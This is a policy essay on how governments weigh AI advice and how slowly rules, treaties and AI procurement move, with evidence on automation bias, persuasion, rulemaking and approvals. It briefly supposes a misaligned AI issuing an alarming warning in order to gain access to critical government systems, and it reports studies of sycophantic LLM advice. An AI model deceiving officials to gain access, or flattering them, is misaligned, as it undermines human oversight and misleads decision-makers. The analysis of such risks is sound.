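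A recommendation to halt a programme is the hardest kind to accept on trust, because officials must give up a lot immediately and success looks the same as a false alarm. Multiplying the probability of disaster by the loss, as with the pumps, doesn't solve the problem when both numbers come from the AI, because an adviser free to choose both could justify almost any recommendation. This is partly why Christiano's hope that AIs could demonstrate the danger of unaligned systems is attractive. If a model disobeys its operators in an experiment, witnesses can check that for themselves, though they would still have to judge what it implies about larger models.

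### How people weigh a machine's advice

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to trust one's own judgement over a machine's advice even when the evidence favours the machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, the political scientists Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

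Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct.

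Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With other factors held constant, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as an instance of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. Describing the AI as extensively tested, which is roughly what a government would tell its utilities about an approved adviser, raised switching by less than two percentage points.

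Participants also switched about 3.5 points more often in the harder rounds. People seem to rely on an adviser slightly more when they are less able to check its advice, whereas a cautious minister should rely on it less. But participants lost nothing by being wrong about an aircraft, and on average they got only about half the practice rounds right, no better than guessing. Experienced engineers who know their own pumps may be much harder to persuade.

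Military training does seem to affect how people respond to AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In rounds where participants could see enough to check the answer, the comparison group followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The estimates are 18.2% and 8.3% when counting only trials where the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

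The public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. Kahn and her colleagues conclude that people discount good advice more readily than they accept bad advice, and that training which reduces one error may not reduce the other. Both percentages probably exaggerate the resistance. The analysis covers about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes rounds where the participant and the AI already agreed. If so, participants who had the right answer from the start and kept it were counted as rejecting correct advice.

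Both kinds of error have killed people in real conflicts. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

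Studies outside the military have reached conflicting results. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, an influential 2015 paper found that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a human's, while a well-known 2019 paper found that people preferred advice from an AI. The management scholar Jackson Lu and seven co-authors tried to reconcile the two by analyzing 163 studies covering about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect, when they considered it more capable than a human and saw no need for the decision to take personal circumstances into account. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations, a medium effect.

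By that account, people ought to accept AI advice about software flaws fairly readily, since AIs are plainly good at finding them and the advice concerns a machine rather than a person. But a plant manager may well feel, often rightly, that the plant is unusual and that a general recommendation ignores its old pumps and odd wiring.

Another pooled analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers about 76,000 people and finds an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations among consumers. It also reports that resistance is changing quickly and often depends on how researchers measure it. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pools 32 experiments on ways of reducing aversion and finds that they work, with an average effect of 0.23. The second figure can't be subtracted from the first because the studies measured different things, but neither suggests that people have a fixed, general refusal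 to listen to machines.

For officials, the most relevant distinction may be between judging advice and having to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which bystanders rated AI and human advice equally well, but people who had to decide whether to follow the advice generally preferred a human's. The preference was weaker when the decision had little to do with them personally. If this holds in government, commentators will praise an AI's plan for the water plants more readily than the officials responsible for it will adopt it.

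### Conversations with language models

Most of those studies concern advisers that give a verdict without further discussion. A language model can answer objections, which makes it more persuasive, but it may also flatter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave each participant ten decisions from a set of 30. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with an AI instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without AI. The models slanted their advice towards what each person already favoured, but the advice still moved people away from their first leaning and brought their choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations.

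That is encouraging for anyone who needs thousands of utilities to do the same thing. But if the AI is wrong, the utilities would all make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like evidence that the advice was right.

People also seem not to mind that an argument comes from a machine. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read a message about a public policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some saw it labeled as written by an expert AI model, and others as written by a human policy expert. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* that the messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average and that the label made no difference, although most participants believed it.

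AI is less persuasive when people think it favours the party they oppose. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind while staying truthful. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Those given the strongest version of this message also saw a picture of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a leading politician of that party.

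Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief dropped from 34% to 22%. People who had seen the warning stayed engaged, and wrote and argued more. The warning's effect was no larger among the most committed partisans, so their resistance alone does not explain it.

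This gives some support to Shulman's idea of an AI audited by one's own side, since part of the resistance came from people's beliefs about whose AI it was. It also shows how easily an opponent could weaken a public adviser's influence, although nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained. The warning was a single message before one conversation, which is very mild compared with years of hostile coverage. It also reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy by 0.24 standard deviations, so an attack on the adviser may also reduce support for officials who consult it.

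### Officials and officers

Some officials already take advice from AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Penta Group of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. About six in ten used AI at least daily, most often for background research on policies and for writing. The share who said that AI informs their view of a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, about the same as the shares for experts and web searches. Among Republicans, 69% used AI every day, compared with 57% of Democrats, while 5% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats did not use it in their daily work at all.

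Using an AI for background reading, as a quarter of Washington does, takes much less trust than stopping a programme because of its warning. Senior officers, at least, attach conditions to their trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system in a fictional large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in the system's precision, independence, regulation, expected casualties and other features.

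On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.11 higher for the most precise systems than for moderately precise ones. Full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with shared control between the AI and a person, and international regulation raised it. The highest level of civilian deaths had the largest effect, reducing trust by 0.31. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but then accepted that AI is a big part of the future.

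The officers rated hypothetical weapons and other military systems before most of the recent progress in AI, so the pattern in their answers matters more than the exact figures. They wanted proof of accuracy, a person in control and rules enforced by an outside body. An AI developer could supply evidence of accuracy fairly quickly, but international regulation would take longer because it needs agreement among the same governments that are waiting for a reason to trust the AI. Lushenko also expects that leaders who went to war on an AI's recommendation could face censure or lose their posts if the war failed. Officers who share that expectation are unlikely to think the AI's advice would protect them from blame.

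### What the public thinks

Some protective measures need no public support, but a politician deciding whether to back a controversial one will look at the polls. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), the survey found that 49% used AI chatbots, 40% thought AI would make society worse, and nearly two-thirds thought it was advancing too fast. About 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI, and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly.

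Few people seem to conclude from this that the government should leave AI unregulated. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said it had done too little. If an AI advised the government to limit AI training, people might therefore support the limit, though they might not trust the AI or the agency in charge.

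This confidence also depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do. Shulman described a similar reversal over COVID-19 vaccines, which some Republicans came to distrust after the Biden administration took over a programme that Trump had started. He expects that even an AI built by conservatives would have told them that refusing the vaccine was killing their own voters. It might have, but human doctors of every political persuasion gave them much the same advice, and some still refused.

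The vaccines are a useful indication of how far a protective measure spreads when it is free and officials recommend it. Americans received the first doses outside trials on December 14, 2020, and by April 18, 2021, half of all adults had received at least one, according to the CDC. Limited supply explains much of that delay, since many states had only just opened vaccination to every adult. After that, almost anyone who wanted a dose could get one, but the share of adults with at least one dose didn't reach 70% until August 2, 106 days later. At that pace, the unvaccinated share was halving about every 144 days, more than three times the 43 days assumed for the water plants.

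Two years later, in May 2023, about 81% of the whole population had received at least one dose and about 70% had completed the initial course. Only 17% had taken the updated booster, which had been available since the previous September. Software patches can spread more easily than vaccines because many devices install updates without asking anyone. Where a person has to agree each time, booster uptake may be a better guide to patching rates than initial vaccination, since new flaws keep turning up and each one needs another patch.

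## How accepted advice becomes policy

A government can order people to install a patch instead of persuading each of them, but an order takes time too. Suppose the head of the national environment agency believes the AI's warning about the water plants and agrees that every utility must install the patch within 30 days. The utilities are not yet legally required to do anything. In most democracies, an agency can impose duties on companies and local governments only if an existing law gives it the power, so the agency's lawyers start by looking for such a law.

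### From a leader's agreement to a binding rule

If the lawyers find such a law, officials draft the rule. They decide which plants it covers, what counts as proof of installation and what a plant that can't stop its pumps should do instead. They also estimate costs and benefits. Other agencies then check the draft for conflicts with their own rules. In the United States, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important rules before the agency proposes them and again before it makes them final, normally for up to 90 days each time. Between the two reviews, the agency publishes the proposal, takes public comments, often for 60 days, and must answer the significant ones. The final rule usually takes effect a month or two after publication.

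If the lawyers find no existing power to issue the rule, the legislature has to grant it. Someone must sponsor a bill, get it through committee and win a vote in each chamber. The legislature may also have to provide money, because a utility with no engineer can't comply. Once the rule is final, opponents can sue, and inspectors still have to find out who has ignored it.

An AI could do much of this work in a day or two, including drafting the text, estimating the costs, searching other rules for conflicts and answering thousands of comments. But a comment period has to give those affected, such as a small utility, time to notice the proposal and object, and a more intelligent AI can't make a committee chair schedule a vote. When agencies clear a rule with each other, an AI can spot that two rules conflict, but the agencies still have to bargain over which one gives way.

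Litigation has already blocked a federal cybersecurity requirement for American water systems. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected public water systems. It issued the requirement in a memorandum reinterpreting existing rules, which let it skip a public comment period. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the agency withdrew it in October. A better analyst might have predicted the lawsuit, but the agency would still have had to choose between a slow rulemaking process and a faster one that left the requirement easier to challenge in court.

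Governments can require fixes to their own computers more quickly. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, can give civilian federal agencies a deadline for patching a flaw without consulting the public first, but those orders don't apply to a town's water plant.

### How often governments follow advice

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, probably has the best record of what officials do with expert advice. It checks at least once a year whether agencies have carried out its recommendations. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report*, in each year from 2020 to 2023 agencies had implemented between 75% and 77% of the recommendations made four years earlier. In 2024 the share was 70%. For 2025 GAO allowed agencies a fifth year, explaining that problems had become more complex and often involved several agencies, and the share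 was 77%, still short of GAO's 80% target. The extra year could account for the whole increase, so the 2025 figure is not evidence that agencies got faster.

The share of GAO's cybersecurity recommendations that agencies have implemented depends on which recommendations are counted. GAO has made over 4,400 since 2010, and by February 2026 agencies had fully implemented about 83% of them, leaving more than 730 outstanding. GAO (2024) counted only the 1,610 recommendations in its public reports on four main cybersecurity challenges, and agencies had implemented 65% of those by May 2024. The larger total probably includes many restricted recommendations that tell one agency to correct one weakness in one system, which is easier than changing how several agencies work together. If so, the lower figure is the better guide to policy advice. Both counts include recent recommendations that agencies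 had barely had time to consider.

The five-year rate varies considerably by department. It was 86% at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), and 67% at the Department of Defense, according to Legis1. GAO also writes to department heads about the open recommendations it considers most important. Between May 2025 and the middle of 2026, Homeland Security implemented five of its 39, the Department of Defense 17 of 79, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence one of 14. Together they implemented about 17% in a little over a year, even though these recommendations had the personal attention of the department heads. The lists lean towards hard cases, because easy recommendations tend to have come off them already.

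Disagreement explains little of the backlog. Agencies normally tell GAO in writing whether they accept a recommendation, and they accept most. One open recommendation concerns operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as a water plant's pumps. In March 2024, GAO recommended that CISA issue guidance on how the federal agencies responsible for each industry should work together on threats to these systems. Homeland Security agreed. An AI could have drafted the guidance in an afternoon, but GAO was still asking for it in July 2026.

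Congress shows a similar pattern. GAO has made more than 1,150 recommendations to it since 2000, and nearly a quarter remained unresolved in April 2026, according to FedManager's *GAO* (2026). GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) lists 277 as still open. Bills introduced over two Congresses would have dealt with 103 of these, more than a third, but lacked enough votes or a place on the agenda. Congress fully addressed 11 recommendations in the year to May 2026, including one from January 2008 on controlling the cost of experiments in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

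Congress adopts advice faster when it can attach it to a bill that has to pass anyway. GAO (2026) counts more than 60 directives consistent with its work in a single annual defence act. An adviser who has the legal text ready when the committees start writing that act could avoid a year's wait for the next one.

Governments can also undo reforms they have implemented. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to devise a national cyber strategy, published a long list of proposals. A successor project rates progress on them each year. The share it rated fully implemented fell from nearly half in 2024 to about a third in 2025, largely because of cuts to staff and budgets. GAO's implementation rates would not reflect such a reversal if GAO had already closed the recommendation.

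### A reporting law, from 2020 to 2026

One of the Solarium Commission's proposals was a national law requiring companies to tell the government about serious cyberattacks. Officials can't warn other targets about an attack they haven't heard of. The case for such a law soon grew stronger with the hack of the software company SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020, and the ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. Even so, Congress left a reporting requirement out of that year's defence act. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) recounts how Russia's invasion of Ukraine then added to fears of attacks on American infrastructure. The president signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on March 15, 2022, two years after the Commission's proposal.

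The act requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA expected its proposed rule to cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Congress gave CISA two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it, so the agency could have taken three and a half years without missing a deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

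CISA published its proposal on April 4, 2024, 20 days after the first deadline. Commenters asked it to cover fewer organisations, reduce the burden, define its terms more clearly and avoid duplicating other federal reporting rules. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported a new target of May 2026, and the statutory deadline passed that October. CISA then scheduled public meetings for March and early April 2026 to hear from industry again. A lapse in the department's funding prevented them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). CISA held them in June instead, as Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) describe in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*. By then it aimed to finish the rule in September, but it missed that target too and didn't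 send the text to OIRA for review until October 1. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the rule was still under review on November 11.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the proposal, including a 63-day call for public views | March 15, 2022 to April 4, 2024 | 751 |
| Formal comment period | to July 3, 2024 | 90 |
| Studying comments and redrafting | to mid-February 2026 | about 590 |
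| Reopened consultation, delayed by the funding lapse | to the end of June 2026 | about 137 |
| Finishing the text | to October 1, 2026 | about 93 |
| White House review | from October 1, 2026 | unfinished on November 11 |

The rule therefore took 1,661 days to get from the president's signature to its last review. An AI could have done little to shorten the consultation and the funding lapse, which took up about 290 of those days. The remaining 1,371 or so days were spent inside the government. No public record shows how much of that time went to analysis and how much to waiting for someone to decide, so any estimate of the time an AI could have saved depends on an assumption about that split. If all 1,371 days were analysis and an AI did it 100 times faster, the rule would have reached its last review after about 304 days. If only half were analysis, it would have taken about 982 days,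 or two years and eight months.

The truth is probably nearer the second figure, or worse. CISA issued its proposal almost exactly when the law required it, which suggests that officials worked to the deadline rather than as fast as the analysis allowed. Some of the later trouble was analytical, and an AI could have compared the draft with every other federal reporting rule before publication. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was still describing the "attention" this problem had needed. But deciding how many companies should bear the burden is a political choice, and companies that dislike the decision will object however good CISA's analysis is.

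AISI found that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and even 304 days is longer than that. The 304 days also leave out the two years Congress took to pass the act and the wait for the rule to take effect. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect in early 2027. The rule will require a water plant to report a break-in, but not to prevent one.

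Other American rules suggest that political priority matters at least as much as the quantity of work. The health department proposed changes to the certification of medical software on December 29, 2025 and published the final version 303 days later. At that pace, CISA would have finished its rule by February 2025. However, the health department was mostly removing requirements, which makes the comparison favorable to it. It also reached a final version by scaling back its proposal after many objections, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed to remove, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). By contrast, two cybersecurity rules for federal contractors dating from 2023 were still not final in July 2026 (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

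Meanwhile, CISA could still improve its voluntary measures. On November 9, with the rule still under review, it launched a more detailed form for organisations that report incidents voluntarily. An AI's recommendation could also be issued as voluntary guidance, which willing organisations could adopt at once, but the utilities that most need an order are presumably the least likely to follow it.

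### Europe and China

The European Union's NIS2 directive imposes a similar reporting duty. Important organisations must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Unlike CIRCIA, the directive also requires them to manage their security risks. The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, and the Parliament and national governments adopted it two years later. A directive generally binds companies only once each country has written it into national law, and countries had until October 17, 2024 to do so.

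Most member states missed the deadline. In November 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to report that they had fully written the directive into national law, and in May 2025 it sent 19 of them a second, sterner warning. Germany's law took effect in December 2025, nearly 14 months late and five years after the original proposal.

Still, the European design gave some protection early. Belgium passed its NIS2 law on time, so a Belgian hospital had duties under the directive while a German hospital was waiting for the Bundestag and an American one for CISA. But as with patches, partial coverage does little against an attacker who can choose any European target and will look for the country furthest behind.

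Chinese regulators can issue binding measures without a vote in the legislature and with little risk of being overruled in court. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI services, and a softened version took effect four months later, on August 15. That is about as quick as rule-making for a whole industry gets without an emergency. But the same agency took nearly two years over its rules on reporting cyber incidents, the final version of which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within an hour. It published the draft in December 2023, and the rules took effect in November 2025, which is not much faster than a European legislature manages.

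Without votes or lawsuits, a government can issue a rule in four months, but it usually takes longer because officials still have to consult other ministries and decide that the matter is urgent. An AI adviser that persuaded a Chinese regulator of the urgency might save more time than one that persuaded an American regulator, because fewer people could then delay the rule, even if it was a bad one.

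### Agreement between states

A limit on AI training also requires several governments to agree on a text, which each must then put through its own version of these steps. Each government needs some way to check that the others comply. The closest precedents are arms control agreements, where verification caused much of the delay.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began formal talks on banning nuclear tests in October 1958. The talks stalled over underground explosions, which instruments of the time could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, and the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. In July 1963 negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed on a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. Those last talks took less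 than two weeks, and the treaty was in force by October. Most of the nearly five years went into finding a ban that both sides could check and would accept, not into drafting it. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which both sides continued for decades.

Intrusive inspection came much later. American and Soviet negotiators began talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, the Soviets walked out in 1983, and the two countries' leaders signed a treaty in December 1987 that let inspectors visit missile bases and monitor the gates of a factory. Destroying the missiles took another three years. A change of Soviet leader in 1985 did more to end the deadlock than any new argument about verification, and an AI adviser cannot control when a country changes leaders.

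AI could help more with the technical side. A reliable way to tell a nuclear test from an earthquake would have given negotiators in 1958 one less thing to argue about. The equivalent today would be the chip mechanisms and privacy-preserving inspections on Carlsmith's list, which engineers could design and test before any government agrees to talk. Governments would still have to let foreigners near their data centres, and an inspector who can confirm that a training run is small may also learn other things.

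Existing working methods save much time. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took about a year to negotiate, partly because the two countries had spent 15 years inspecting each other's weapons under an earlier agreement. Even with that experience and both presidents' support, ratification took another ten months.

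## How governments and militaries buy and approve AI systems

An official who wants an AI's help with a rule or a treaty may not be allowed to use it. Suppose the environment agency wants an aligned AI to study the network plans of all 10,000 water plants and recommend which to fix first. The plans would be very useful to an attacker, and the AI runs on a company's computers, so the agency can't send the plans until it has bought the service and approved its security.

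An AI developer can email an agency general advice, such as a list of flaws, without a contract. Buying and approving the AI matters when good advice depends on information that only the government holds, such as inspection records or intelligence reports, or when the AI has to work inside government systems.

### From a stated need to a working system

In the United States, an agency must first state what it needs. If it wants to survey utilities, the Paperwork Reduction Act may require it to publish the questions for comment and get approval from the White House budget office. That takes six to nine months, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

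The agency then needs money, and federal budgeting starts about a year and a half before the fiscal year opens on October 1. An agency that discovers a need in December 2026 has missed the start of the cycle for fiscal 2028. If it waits for the next cycle, it gets the money in October 2028 at the earliest, 22 months after noticing the need, and it has to guess what AI will be able to do by then. It can also apply to the Technology Modernization Fund, which has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, including $18.2 million for generative AI at the State Department. But applicants must write detailed multiyear plans and usually have to promise repayment, and the fund's legal authority recently lapsed for two months.

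Signing a contract can be quick if both sides want it. On February 27, 2026, the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI, Claude. At the time, the military could use Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT only on unclassified systems (ExecutiveGov, *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*). Sixty-three days later, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their models on its classified networks (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Talks about classified access were already under way in February, so the negotiations took somewhat longer than 63 days.

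A US government agency can't use an AI system until one of its officials signs an authorisation to operate, which is a formal security approval. The official relies on a security assessment made at one point in time, and a major change to the system usually triggers another assessment. Agencies don't publish a common average for how long approval takes, but individual accounts range from a few weeks to more than a year.

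Cloud services, which include most leading AIs, also go through FedRAMP, a government-wide programme that checks a service once so that agencies can reuse most of the work. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, reported in 2025 that authorisations were taking about five weeks on average, down from more than a year. That figure excludes the time a company spends preparing paperwork and, on the traditional route, finding an agency to sponsor it. Some suppliers never apply. In early 2025, GSA reportedly wanted Cursor, a popular AI tool for programmers, but chose another product because Cursor's maker had no plans to seek FedRAMP approval.

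Classified work adds checks on the company's staff and premises. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Claude received FedRAMP's highest level of approval in June 2025, and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July. But Anthropic says it first deployed on classified networks in June 2024, a year before the FedRAMP approval. It could probably deploy that early because it supplied the model through partners whose own systems the government had already approved. Other developers that want to deploy quickly would benefit from such a partner.

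These approvals don't carry over fully to the next model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the military uses it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Such testing is sensible, but the best closed models lead open-weight ones in hacking by only four to seven months, and testing uses up part of that lead. A government that takes four months to approve each model may therefore be defending itself with an AI hardly better at hacking than one that criminals can download.

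Then people have to learn the new system. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the staff who depend on it takes much longer. The 18-month figure in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) is the users' own forecast for the whole change, and people who like a tool have a reason to exaggerate the trouble of losing it.

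An agency that spent nine months getting its survey approved and then waited 18 months for a budget cycle would take 27 months to reach the point where it could sign a contract. If it already had funding and had approved a platform that included the AI, it might start within weeks. Most of the difference comes from what the agency did before it needed the AI.

### The adoption gap

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025) argues that the US government is falling further behind private companies in using AI, and that this could leave it unable to handle the dangers AI creates. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the difference was growing. Public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. Adoption was also uneven within the government. The Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts,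 although most federal IT spending has historically been outside the department.

This evidence is suggestive but imprecise. Job advertisements show whether the government is hiring AI specialists, but an agency can buy and use a lot of AI without hiring many specialists. Some of the surveys mixed federal agencies with schools, hospitals and charities.

The argument that the gap will grow is stronger than the measurements of its size. Vaintrob points out that the causes of slow adoption are mostly old, such as scarce technical staff, outdated computers, messy data and officials who gain little from taking a risk. They will not go away just because AI improves. Meanwhile, companies that use AI well will earn money and experience that help them adopt the next system. If AI progress speeds up, a government that stays one year behind will fall further behind in capability every year. She acknowledges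 that the gap might not widen if AI adoption became a top national priority, if progress stalled, or if the government took more direct control of AI development.

Vaintrob worries about two outcomes in particular. In one, the government never catches up. It can't tell what AI companies are doing or enforce its rules, so the companies in effect regulate themselves. In the other, the government adopts AI slowly until a crisis, then very fast. Agencies cut corners on testing, may have fewer suppliers to bargain with, and install systems that are more capable, and so more dangerous, than the earlier ones they could have learned on.

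An urgent warning from an aligned AI could easily bring about the second outcome. A government that believed a catastrophic AI was six months away would want to connect the AI that warned it to every important system at once. A misaligned AI seeking access to those systems would have good reason to issue the same warning.

She first proposes measures that would make adoption both faster and safer. Agencies could fast-track systems that have already passed vetting, accept one another's approvals and use standard contract terms. They could also hire engineers, tidy up their data and build the capacity to test advanced models themselves. In case the government stays incapable, she suggests strengthening independent auditors and institutions in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands, and working directly with AI companies on safety. To prepare for a rush to adopt AI, people outside the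 government could organise standby teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow quickly, and build tools that already meet agencies' requirements.

But outside teams and tools would face the same obstacles. An expert without a security clearance can't read classified plans, and in a crisis an agency would still have to approve a tool, pay for it and train staff to use it. That could take as long as building one in-house. This objection is decisive if the team is only a list of names. It is much weaker if agencies have already cleared the people, authorised the tools and signed contracts they can activate when needed. However, those preparations require agencies to act early, and their slowness is the reason an outside team is needed.

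Critics of faster adoption also worry that officials who can't do their jobs without a company's AI may hesitate to restrict that company. Vaintrob shares some of this concern and thinks Microsoft, whose software is used throughout the federal government, may already benefit from such dependence at the country's expense. But she argues that a government with little expertise of its own would be even easier for suppliers to influence. This is a stronger argument for hiring engineers than for buying AI subscriptions. Neither would help if governments fail to regulate AI because they are unwilling rather than unable.

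### What agencies had adopted by 2026

A year after Vaintrob's essay, the federal government was using much more AI. Brookings counted over 3,600 uses reported by 41 agencies for 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and about five times the 2023 figure. The number of small agencies reporting any use rose from none to 11.

These counts are rough. Agencies report their own uses, and some listed a statistical programming language as AI or entered the same tool several times. Clearer instructions probably account for part of the rise. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or hadn't started.

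Adoption was also very concentrated, with five large agencies accounting for more than half of the total. Large agencies averaged 211 uses each, midsize ones 48 and small ones five, and the large agencies' share had grown from 69% to 76% in a year. Vaintrob's claim about a gap between the government and companies may therefore now be too pessimistic for the biggest departments, but a similar gap is opening between large and small agencies. One of the biggest departments might consider an aligned AI's advice while the small regulator responsible for a particular danger has no approved way to use the AI.

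Staff with AI skills remain scarce. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the government had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. Staff cuts in early 2025 may have removed specialists hired months earlier, because recent recruits are the easiest to dismiss. Contractors took part in 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies gave details. This suggests that the government can often try out an AI by itself but needs a supplier to run it at scale, which makes the worry about dependence more serious.

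Brookings also found a lack of trust, both inside and outside the government. Technologists said they needed a supervisor's explicit permission to experiment and would otherwise choose something conventional. Only 16% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. Incomplete reporting by agencies did not help, since more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses already in operation lacked some of the safeguard information the White House requires. Agencies that omit this information in an ordinary year are unlikely to provide it during a crisis.

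### Weapons and faster military routes

Militaries take far longer when an AI's advice calls for new equipment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. Major programmes now take an average of more than 12 years to deliver a capability, and GAO expects the average to rise, partly because several programmes have delayed important steps without changing their promised delivery dates. These programmes build submarines, missiles and aircraft, so the average is relevant if an AI recommends a new system for intercepting drones or detecting missiles, but it is a poor guide to how long it takes to install a chatbot.

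The Pentagon created a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and equipment that it hopes to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes GAO examined entered it with immature technology. Seven of eight programmes now on the route still have technology that needs more work, and others have ended without producing anything that troops could use. A shorter schedule doesn't help much if engineers haven't solved the main technical problem. An AI might help more with this than with delays caused by committee schedules, because some of the unfinished work is engineering.

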